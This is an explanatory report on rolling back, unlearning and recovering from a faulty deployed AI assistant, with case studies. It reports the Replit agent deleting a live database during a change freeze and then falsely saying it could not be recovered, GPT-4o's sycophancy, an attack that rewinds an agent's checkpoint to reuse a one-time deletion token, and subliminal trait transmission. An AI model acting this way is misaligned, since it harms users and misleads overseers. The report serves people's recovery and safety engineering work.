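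The measured gains were far smaller, because the tests involved several removals in different places. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 removals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 removals from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On the harder ImageNet collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and the share of photographs whose right label was among the model's top five fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

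Sharding stops helping when removals reach about three times the number of shards, because most shards then need retraining. With 20 shards, 60 random removals would affect 19 of them on average. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also criticizes SISA for the computation it requires when requests affect several shards at once. An operator can make it likely that fewer shards will need retraining by grouping the examples it is most likely to remove. For example, the retailer might put all contractor-graded conversations in one shard.

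Researchers still build on SISA for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), but it suits a large language model poorly. With 20 shards, the retailer would have to run 20 70-billion-weight models for every answer, loading 2.8 TB of weights instead of 140 GB. If it trained a separate adapter on each shard instead, the adapters would add only 14 GB to the base model, but the retailer would still have to combine 20 predictions for every word.

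### Exact replay without the bad examples

An operator can also use Abdullah X's replay log to retrain a single model without the unwanted examples. Each 32-byte record in the log has the following fields:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the examples and their order | 8 | Checks the record against the separate list of examples |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces the random choices |
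| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the step |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | Shows which update the batch belongs to |
| Batch length | 2 | Checks the shape of the batch |
| Flags | 2 | Marks the last batch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged record |

Before the replay, the operator makes a copy of the training data without the unwanted examples. The software loads a state saved before the model trained on any of them, then follows the log. Whenever it reaches the identifier of a missing example, it inserts a fixed placeholder text with a weight of zero, which takes up the same space in the batch but contributes nothing to the gradient.

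The placeholder matters because dropping the example would change the shape of the batch, and therefore how the results are rounded. Abdullah X tried this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and the final weights differed in every case. They also differed when the software repacked the remaining examples into full batches.

The training software has to add up the errors in a batch instead of averaging them. In an average over four examples, each counts for a quarter, but if one is removed, each of the others counts for a third. In a sum, removing one example doesn't change how much the others contribute. The software skips any update with no remaining examples, because the AdamW optimizer can change the weights even when the gradient is zero.

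Abdullah X tested the method by comparing each replay with a separate run that used all the data but gave the unwanted examples a weight of zero.

| Model | Examples removed | Optimizer steps repeated | Same weights and optimizer values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 20 early ones of 20,256 | 100% | Yes |
| Pythia 160M | 203 from the middle | 80.3% | Yes |
| Pythia 160M | 203 late ones | 40.8% | Yes |
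| Pythia 160M | 1,013 at random | 100% | Yes |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 at random of 20,256 | 100% | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 100% | Yes |

Every bit matched, but the two runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both in the same way. The matches also show only that the replay equals the original run with some examples blanked out. Fresh training on the remaining data would give different weights.

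Abdullah X has shown exact replay only on a single GPU, and the retailer needs at least thirteen. The retailer could still retrain without the bad examples, which would remove their influence even if the result wasn't reproducible bit for bit. But an auditor could not then confirm the result by repeating the work and comparing hashes.

Even exact removal of examples may not change the model's behaviour. When Abdullah X tested the Llama model on the 400 removed examples, its scores were almost the same before and after removal. This result may mean little, because the experiment didn't establish how much the model had learned from those examples. The retailer would still have to repeat its refund tests on the rebuilt assistant, especially since other conversations may have taught the same habit.

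### How scattered examples make replay expensive

Suppose an operator has to remove k examples scattered at random among n that the training used in order. The k examples divide the other n − k into k + 1 groups: those before the first removed example, those between each removed example and the next, and those after the last. Since the positions are random, all the groups have the same average size, (n − k)/(k + 1). The first removed example comes immediately after the first group, so its average position is

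(n − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (n + 1)/(k + 1).

When 400 examples are scattered at random among 4,000, the first appears on average at position 4,001/401, or about 10. Replay has to start around there, so it saves almost no time. The Llama replay took 1,715 seconds, compared with 1,723 for the original training.

Far fewer removals are enough to cause this. If training makes a single pass through the data and a state was saved immediately before the first removed example, removing one random example means repeating half the training on average, and removing twenty means repeating 95%. Suppose twenty of the retailer's customers each wanted one conversation removed, from anywhere in the 20 million conversations of the first 200 nights. The earliest would on average fall on night 10, so the retailer would have to repeat 191 nights of training, which takes about 32 days. A thousand removals would take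 little longer than twenty, so it makes sense to collect requests and handle them together.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights directly, which is faster than retraining but leaves some error. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, place most such methods in three groups: some correct the model using the remaining data, some estimate the influence of the deleted data and subtract it, and some use gradients saved during training to estimate the steps that training would have taken without that data. The errors build up over repeated deletions, so Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose a way to tell when an operator should retrain from scratch. They tested only linear models, which are far simpler than language models. One early method for language models was to train in reverse on the unwanted text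 so that the model would be less likely to produce it, but Abdullah X notes that this can destabilize the model. Whether an outsider can verify any kind of unlearning is a separate problem. For the contractor's batch, an approximate method may be enough, because the retailer only needs the refund promises to stop and can test whether they have. A change in the model's answers would not be enough for a customer who wants her conversations removed from the model.

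## Carrying out the rollback and rehearsing it

Suppose the retailer decides to restore the version from night 139. Its customers are still talking to the night-200 assistant, and the next round of training starts this evening. Its other software has also changed over the past two months, so the old version may not understand the data it receives. A safe order of work is:

1. Freeze learning.
2. Stop new writes to memory.
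3. Load the saved version on machines that customers cannot reach.
4. Check that it works with today's data formats and filters.
5. Send it a small share of traffic.
6. Compare its answers with those of the faulty version.
7. Move the rest of the traffic.
8. Keep the faulty version for investigation.

Freezing learning means stopping both the nightly training and the job that deploys new weights. If the retailer left them running, the software would train the night-200 weights further and by morning replace the restored version with a night-201 version that still had the fault.

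The retailer can stop writes to memory by making the store read-only. The assistant can then look up a customer's past orders but can't save new notes. The retailer should copy the store at the same time, because investigators will want to see what the faulty version wrote. Making the store read-only doesn't remove those notes, so the retailer has to remove them separately.

One server can fetch the 140 GB of weights in about two minutes over a network link that carries 1.25 GB a second. But if fifty servers fetch them from one store over that link, the last server finishes after 93 minutes. The retailer can save most of this time by keeping a few recent versions on the servers' own disks. Before going further, staff should compare the hash of every loaded file with the one recorded on night 139.

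### Fitting an old version to current data

An old version can load without errors and still misread its input. Suppose the retailer's order system sends the assistant a one-letter status with each order. Until night 160, R meant "received", and since then it has meant "refund approved". The night-139 assistant's instructions give the old meaning, so it would tell customers waiting for refunds that their parcels had arrived. Staff can catch this by running the old version on a few thousand recent requests, without sending its answers to customers, and reading a sample of those answers.

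The retailer also has to decide which parts to restore from night 139. It should restore the weights and the system prompt but use today's refund policy documents. It should probably keep the current filter too, if it has fixed a security hole in it since that night. The retailer should write down the chosen combination and test it as a whole, because those versions have never run together.

In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital made a costly mistake of this kind. Its software was not a learning system, but few rollbacks have such a detailed public record. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

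Knight had a router, running on eight servers, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a trading program that began on August 1, 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. The new code reused a flag in incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was also broken by then, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that detected when an order was complete, and nobody had retested Power Peg afterward.

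A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth applied the flag's old meaning, started Power Peg and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. Staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers started Power Peg as well.

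In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Undoing the latest change is a sensible first reaction to a fault, and it might have worked for Knight if the old code had been correct. Knight restored the old software, but the flag kept its new meaning. Knight could have limited the loss by disconnecting the router, but the SEC found that it had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. The retailer should decide in advance who may switch the assistant off and send customers to human staff if the restored version also misbehaves.

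### Moving customers across

An operator launching a new version usually sends it a small share of traffic first and waits, since the other customers still have a version that works. Waiting during a rollback keeps the other customers on the faulty version for longer.

Suppose the night-200 assistant promises an improper refund in 2% of conversations, and the retailer wants to confirm that the night-139 version does not. If the old version had the same rate, the chance of seeing no such promise in 300 conversations would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Finding none in 300 is therefore good evidence that the old version's rate is lower, although the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

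| Share of traffic on the restored version | Time to reach 300 conversations | Improper promises by the faulty version meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 hours | About 594 |
| 10% | 43 minutes | About 54 |

These figures assume 100,000 conversations spread evenly over the day. Starting at 10% is clearly better here if the checks on recorded requests went well. If the old version might do something worse than promise refunds, such as reveal addresses, 1% is safer.

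The choice of what to compare matters just as much. Customers like to hear that they will get their money back, so they may well rate the faulty assistant above the restored one. Such ratings can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

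None of OpenAI's required pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval had thus influenced both the training and the trial meant to check it.

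A test suite that missed a fault before launch can't confirm that a rollback has removed it. The retailer needs its refund questions ready before it moves any traffic, and should run them on both versions. It should also keep each customer on one version throughout a conversation. Otherwise the restored assistant may take over a conversation in which the faulty one has already made a promise, and any resulting error will count against the wrong version.

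Once the comparison is satisfactory, the retailer can move the remaining traffic in a few large steps and clear cached answers. It then puts the night-200 version and its logs in read-only storage, where no deployment job can pick that version up. Learning should stay off until the retailer has removed the contractor's examples and the later conversations they affected. Restarting it is a separate decision, and it need not happen the same week as the rollback.

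### Four measures of a rollback

An auditor who hears that a rollback "took three hours" needs to know when the clock started and what had happened when it stopped. The retailer could report the following:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the first recorded sign of the fault to the order to roll back | Monday 9:00 to Tuesday 15:00: 30 hours |
| Time to restore | From the order until no customer reaches the faulty version | Tuesday 15:00 to 18:40: 3 hours 40 minutes |
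| Updates lost | Training and deliberate changes that the return discards | 61 nights, 6.1 million conversations |
| Share on the wrong version | Requests answered by any version other than the chosen one, divided by all requests | 4% at 18:00, zero at 18:40 |

Time to decide is the easiest to understate, because the operator chooses which sign counts as the first. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about a Power Peg error between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Counting from the first e-mail instead of the opening adds 89 minutes to the time to decide, during which Knight could have found the fault before it lost any money.

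OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, and watched early use for two days. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took around 24 hours, which OpenAI says was to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Here too, the time to decide depends on the starting point. It was about four days from the start of the release, but longer from the testers' doubts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

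An operator can often make a prompt change like Sunday night's within minutes, which reduces the harm while slower work goes on. But a temporary instruction written for the faulty version may make the restored version behave wrongly. If the retailer tells the night-200 assistant never to discuss refunds, it has to remove that line when it restores the night-139 version, or customers with a valid claim will get no help.

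The number of nights lost is by itself a poor guide to which updates matter. The assistant may have learned little on most of the retailer's 61 nights, while a single prompt edit on night 180 may have stopped it from giving out a wrong telephone number. The report should list the deliberate changes separately, so that staff can decide which to make again.

The retailer should measure the share of answers coming from the wrong version by logging the answers, because a deployment record shows only what staff meant to install. Knight's staff mistakenly believed that all eight servers had the new code. If the retailer's software logs the version identifier with each answer, one forgotten server among fifty will show up as about 2% of traffic. The retailer can then find the server without waiting for complaints.

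### When the software is in customers' hands

Tesla faced a harder version of this problem in October 2021 because it had to change software in its customers' cars. Its Full Self-Driving beta is a driver-assistance system that, despite its name, does not make a car autonomous. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a short delay to version 10.3 after the company's testers found that it handled some left turns at traffic lights worse than before. Tesla then released the version but withdrew it because of a different fault. NDTV reported that users had posted videos of repeated collision warnings when there was no danger, and that some said their cars had braked for no reason.

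Tesla released version 10.3 on Saturday, October 23, and had pulled it by Sunday. Some users said they had lost the beta entirely, so the rollback presumably left their cars at first without the feature, rather than with its previous version. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, cited in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021), Tesla uninstalled 10.3 after reports of unintended emergency braking, then released a corrected version, 10.3.1, to the affected cars. Tesla thus used the withdrawal to make the cars safe while it prepared a repair.

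A formal recall followed, although Tesla had already changed the software in nearly every car. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* lists 11,704 affected vehicles. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Unexpected activation of automatic emergency brake* (2021), a copy of the regulator's record, lists 11,728, with a report date of October 29 and a completion rate of 100%. The counts differ by only 24 cars, but an auditor would want to know which list Tesla used to calculate the share it had repaired.

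That share was already high on the day of the filing. *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (Posky, 2021) reports that 0.2% of the vehicles, or about 23 cars, had not yet received the fix on October 29, six days after its release. An operator that runs its model on its own servers can remove the old version completely by turning the old servers off, but one that ships a model to cars or phones has to wait for each device to connect and install the update. It should therefore report the number of devices still without the update as well as the percentage, and say what those devices can do in the meantime.

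### When there is no earlier version

A new product may have nothing to roll back to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to withdraw it three days later because of an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but would comply.

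Anthropic suspended access quickly, though the public record doesn't show exactly how quickly. *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), IsDown's copy of the company's status notice, is timestamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13, with no time zone. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, Anthropic posted the notice about three and a half hours after it received the directive. The last user may have lost access before or after the notice was posted.

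Anthropic had to end access through the cloud companies that sold the model as well as on its own servers. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon Web Services telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. An operator with resellers should therefore measure the time until the last reseller has complied.

Users could still reach Anthropic's other models. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), a third-party newsletter from Claude Marketplaces, reported that new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable 5 by name received errors. If this is right, chat users could continue with another model, but a company whose software depended on Fable 5 had an outage until it edited its code. Opus 4.8 was also weaker for some work. The newsletter cites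 Anthropic's figures for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, on which Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 69.2%.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on the evening of June 30, 18 days after the suspension. Access returned in stages, starting with a set of US organizations that regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after the government approved this on June 26. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies to follow. Until July 7, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it.

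Some users doubted that they had the same product back, because Anthropic had added a stricter filter. A group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests and reported that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed the filter for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and a switch to Opus 4.8 would hardly explain so large a fall, because the two models score similarly on SWE-Bench Pro. Another possible cause is that the tests counted blocked requests as failures. Claude Marketplaces had warned that programs calling the model directly must handle such refusals themselves.

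Users experience the filter and the model as one product, so an operator that restores a model behind a new filter should test the two together and publish how often the filter now intervenes.

### Rehearsing the return

In 2017 Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*, a list of 28 tests for machine-learning systems in live use. One test is whether the operator can quickly and safely roll a model back to a previously served version. They reasoned that rollback is an emergency procedure, so staff should practise it when there is no emergency. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating the test and running it repeatedly.

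This remains a sound minimum, but it was written for models rather than for assistants with memory stores, learned routers and several filters. A team could pass by reloading last week's weights and never discover that they no longer match the index. For the retailer, a more demanding restoration drill would run as follows:

1. Someone outside the team picks a saved version at random, including versions from before the last change of data format.
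2. The staff on duty restore it from the written instructions, without help from the people who wrote them.
3. A second person checks every server against the list of hashes.
4. The restored version answers recorded requests from the past week, then a small share of real ones if it passes.
5. Staff record the four measures, return to the current version and confirm that nothing from the drill is still in use.

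Having a second person in step 3 takes little effort, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have revealed the missed server and averted Knight's losses. The last step also comes from Knight's history. In October 2011, ten months before the much larger loss, the firm tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, using test data. One trading desk kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to its checklist and made other narrow changes, but did not look more broadly at how its systems might send wrong orders.

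Drill results also go out of date. If the retailer last restored an old version on night 150 and changed the meaning of its order codes on night 160, the successful drill is no evidence that the same version would work on night 200. It makes sense to repeat the drill after any change to data formats, serving software or hardware, as well as on fixed dates.

If an operator succeeds in all twelve monthly drills, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, because a procedure that fails 22% of the time would pass all twelve about one time in twenty. The faults that staff find and repair during drills are probably more useful than the count of successes. An auditor should be wary of a spotless record, since the operator may always run an easy drill, such as restoring yesterday's version on an idle machine. One remedy is for the auditor to order drills without warning.

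### What developers have promised

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, describe rollback as one of several responses to a dangerous model already in use. A developer can also restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove certain capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down if milder measures fail. They advise developers to keep control over access, maintain teams and plans for such incidents, and agree with business customers beforehand that these measures are allowed. Their advice does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can no longer restrict those.

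Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, rather than restrict only some users, because it had no way to check nationality. A developer's plan may include a mild correction that the developer hasn't built the means to carry out, and only a drill is likely to reveal this in time.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Most of these measures should make a rollback less likely, and announcing updates helps outsiders work out when a fault began.

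In June 2026, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe ways around its safeguards as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also creating a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common severity scale that would take into account how much an attacker gains, for how many tasks, with how little effort, and how easily others could find the method. An agreed scale could speed up decisions, because staff and officials would have less to argue about while the model is live. But in their posts, neither company sets a maximum time for restoring an earlier version or commits to rehearsing the restoration.

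## What restoring the model does not undo

By Tuesday evening the night-139 version is answering all of the retailer's customers, but the rollback doesn't undo what the assistant did earlier. In 2% of conversations, or about 2,000 a day, the night-200 version alone promised refunds that the retailer doesn't give, and those messages are still in customers' inboxes. If the assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by sending commands to other software, it may also have issued store credit, cancelled orders and sent e-mails.

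### Which actions can be reversed

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to undo them. It applies the classes to 536 agent tools from 20 servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. The examples in the last column are the retailer's.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Example |
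|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | 333 (62.1%) | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | 31 (5.8%) | Editing an internal delivery note after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | 18 (3.4%) | Placing an order that a supplier will cancel for a fixed fee |
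| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) | Locking a customer out of her account |
| R4, irreversible | No action is enough | 115 (21.5%) | E-mailing one customer's address to another |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

1. Someone recorded the whole earlier state, or the software keeps a history of it.
2. Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
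3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the assistant added $40 of credit to a customer's account. The retailer has the old balance and can write it back, which meets the first two conditions. But if the customer has seen the credit and ordered shoes because of it, the third condition fails. Restoring her balance would leave her with an order she might not have placed otherwise.

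By these labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything, or 57%, are irreversible. But the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, and their check was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the draft label. Sufi rated another 67 tools as less reversible than their draft labels, and six as more reversible. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that even the matches are not independent agreement.

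The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class an operator would most want to rely on. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi's ratings kept only one in that class. Part of the disagreement was over outsiders who learn of a change. The written rules ignore incidental notifications, such as an automatic e-mail about a new credit, but a cautious reviewer may count them. The retailer can still use the three conditions as questions about its own tools, but it should test the answers instead of copying a label.

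Operators can also use the classes before anything goes wrong, by requiring a person's approval for actions in R2 and above. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule of this kind to 1,209 recorded runs in which agents did ordinary work. It would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. In 29 recorded attacks with an identifiable harmful action, their rule would have paused that action every time, while the simpler rule would have paused it in 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on counting web page reads as a way for data to leak out.

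### How undoing a mistake can erase later work

Even when the earlier state is available, writing it back can destroy what people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files. An agent edited each file, and in some trials a colleague then edited it too. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, and all four files gave the same results:

| Method | No later edit | Colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague changed the same line |
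|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | File restored | Colleague's work erased | Colleague's work erased |
| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | File restored | File left for a person to fix | File left for a person to fix |
| Merge the versions | File restored | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept | File left for a person to fix |

The same thing happened with Git, which most software teams use to track changes to code. The registry's documented way to undo an agent's commit (a recorded set of changes) is to move the project's history back by one commit. If a colleague had made a commit in the meantime, this removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, moving back restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was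 in progress.

In a test with SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the harness then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The colleague's row was lost, but the database matched its starting state exactly, so an auditor who checked only for that match would have approved the recovery. A check has to confirm that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes are still there.

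A conditional reversal did better because it put an old value back only if the row still held the value that the agent had written. This preserved later changes to both that row and other rows. The retailer could remove improper credits in the same way, one at a time. Restoring the whole customer database from night 139 would remove them all at once, but it would also erase 61 nights of orders.

These experiments used two or four made-up examples per case, and nobody edited anything while the recovery was running. They show that such losses can happen, but not how often.

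### When a restored agent repeats an action

An agent's software often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the conversation and working state that the agent can resume from after an error. Resuming from a checkpoint doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made. The checkpoint also contains no record of later actions, so the resumed agent may repeat them.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

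1. The software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the $500.
3. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The software restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer hasn't happened yet.
5. The agent sends the $500 again, with a new reference number.

Banks and payment companies use reference numbers to catch duplicates, assuming that a program will retry with the same number. A language model writes each request afresh, so the number changes and the bank treats the retry as a second legitimate transfer. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding on GPUs can still change the text.

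Zheng and colleagues ran the transfer on the coding tool Claude Code, using the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint, and in none of 10 without one. They tested only one model on one task, with the checkpoint placed just before the payment, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But they also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported repeated e-mails and charges.

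Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In another of their experiments, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

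ACRFence, the proposed defence, would log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded reply and the action would not be repeated. If it differed, for example in the recipient, the software would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built this, and they note that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked.

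Later work has focused on checkpoints. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) specifies what a correct resumption is, tests five frameworks against that specification and provides a fix. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists systems that also save an agent's environment, such as AgentRewind, which saves it together with the agent's context. This helps with local files but not with a bank transfer, which is outside any environment the operator can save.

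The retailer faces this risk with any task that was in progress when it switched versions. If the night-200 assistant issued a refund and the night-139 version resumes from a checkpoint taken before the refund, it may pay the customer twice. A simple protection is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, build the refund's reference number from the order number. The payment service can then reject a second refund for the same order, and staff can handle the rare customer who is owed two.

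### What a faulty agent reports about recovery

Staff investigating a fault may want to ask the agent what it did and whether they can reverse it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, did this in July 2025 and got a wrong answer. He was building an app with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted the app's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data was real but the app was a demonstration.

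LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts from July 18. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. Lemkin then tried a rollback and wrote that "the rollback did work". His company's account, published by SaaStr, also calls the agent's claim false and reports that the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which fits less well with Lemkin's post, but all the accounts report that the data was recovered.

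Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, already contradicted the agent by listing database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. His explanation suggests that the model produced a plausible answer to a question it had no information about, although SaaStr wrote that the agent "lied".

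Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. Reports of success need the same caution, since an agent that wrongly reports a backup as destroyed could also report a restoration that never happened. Staff should look for the backup themselves and try to restore it. They should copy the current state first because, according to Replit's guide, a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint. An auditor should give no weight to an assistant's statements about which version it is or what it has undone.

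Replit has since separated the development database from the one customers use. It restores the development database together with the code, and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists files, conversation context and connected databases among a checkpoint's contents. A user who restores a checkpoint therefore gets parts that match each other, as with the retailer's complete saved versions.

### Disclosed information and released weights

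If the faulty assistant told one customer another's address, the retailer can delete the message from its own system but can't make the reader forget it. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message. The retailer can only limit the consequences, for example by warning the customer whose address was disclosed. It needs the withdrawn version's logs to identify her, so it shouldn't delete them during the cleanup.

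Publishing a model's weights is also a disclosure that restoring the model does not undo. Suppose the retailer had released the night-170 weights for other shops to use. It could take down the download page, but every shop that already had the file could keep running it, share it, or train it further. The retailer's filters, routing rules and monitoring run on its own servers, so they would not affect those copies.

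The retailer could still publish a corrected version, along with the hash of the faulty file so that other shops can recognize it. Some shops would switch, but the retailer couldn't count those that didn't. An operator that may need to withdraw a model should therefore offer it through its own servers first, and treat publishing the weights as a separate, irreversible decision.

Private copies are easier to deal with because a contract can require a partner to delete them, though it may not be possible to prove that the partner has done so.

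### Notes written by the faulty version

The retailer made its memory store read-only during the rollback, but the restored assistant still reads from it. Suppose the night-180 version promised a customer a $60 refund and saved the note "Refund of $60 agreed." When she returns, the software puts this note into the prompt of the restored night-139 version, with nothing to indicate that the note is suspect. The assistant may well confirm the refund, even though its weights are free of the fault.

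Returning all the notes to their state on night 139 would remove the note, but also every correct note from the past 61 nights, such as those recording changes of address. Removing or marking notes selectively is better, but is only possible if each note carries the identifier of the version that wrote it. If the software also revises old notes, as ChatGPT's memory does, the retailer needs every past wording, because a faulty version may have rewritten a note that a sound version wrote on night 100.

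Some notes from the faulty version are worth keeping even though they record mistakes. Staff need to know that the customer was promised $60, because she will ask about it and the retailer may honour the promise. The note should record that the promise came from a withdrawn version and that a person must decide whether to honour it.

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, distinguish knowledge from authority. They imagine a delivery company run by software agents, whose supervisor closes a region by giving out no new routes to it. Vehicles keep going there because the agents have stored old routes. Han and Boyle would let the agents keep what they know about routes but require a current authorization for every trip. When the region reopens, the agents can use the old routes again, but approvals from before the closure no longer count. Han and Boyle propose this as a research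 agenda and have run no experiments.

The retailer could follow the same principle by letting the assistant use its notes to understand a customer's history but allowing refunds based only on the current policy and the payment system. A false note could then still lead the assistant to say something wrong, but it could not trigger a refund.

### Models trained on the faulty version's output

The retailer plans to restart nightly training once it has removed the contractor's examples and the conversations with improper refund promises. Any remaining conversations from those nights still contain text that faulty versions of the model wrote. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a loop in which data shapes a model, the model guides an agent's actions, and the actions produce new data. Through this loop, a fault can return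 to a model that the operator has already repaired.

It may be able to do so even through text that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect called subliminal learning, whose design *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes:

1. A prompt gives one model, the teacher, a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences like 845, 778, 982.
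3. Researchers train a second model, the student, on those continuations, which never mention the trait.
4. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

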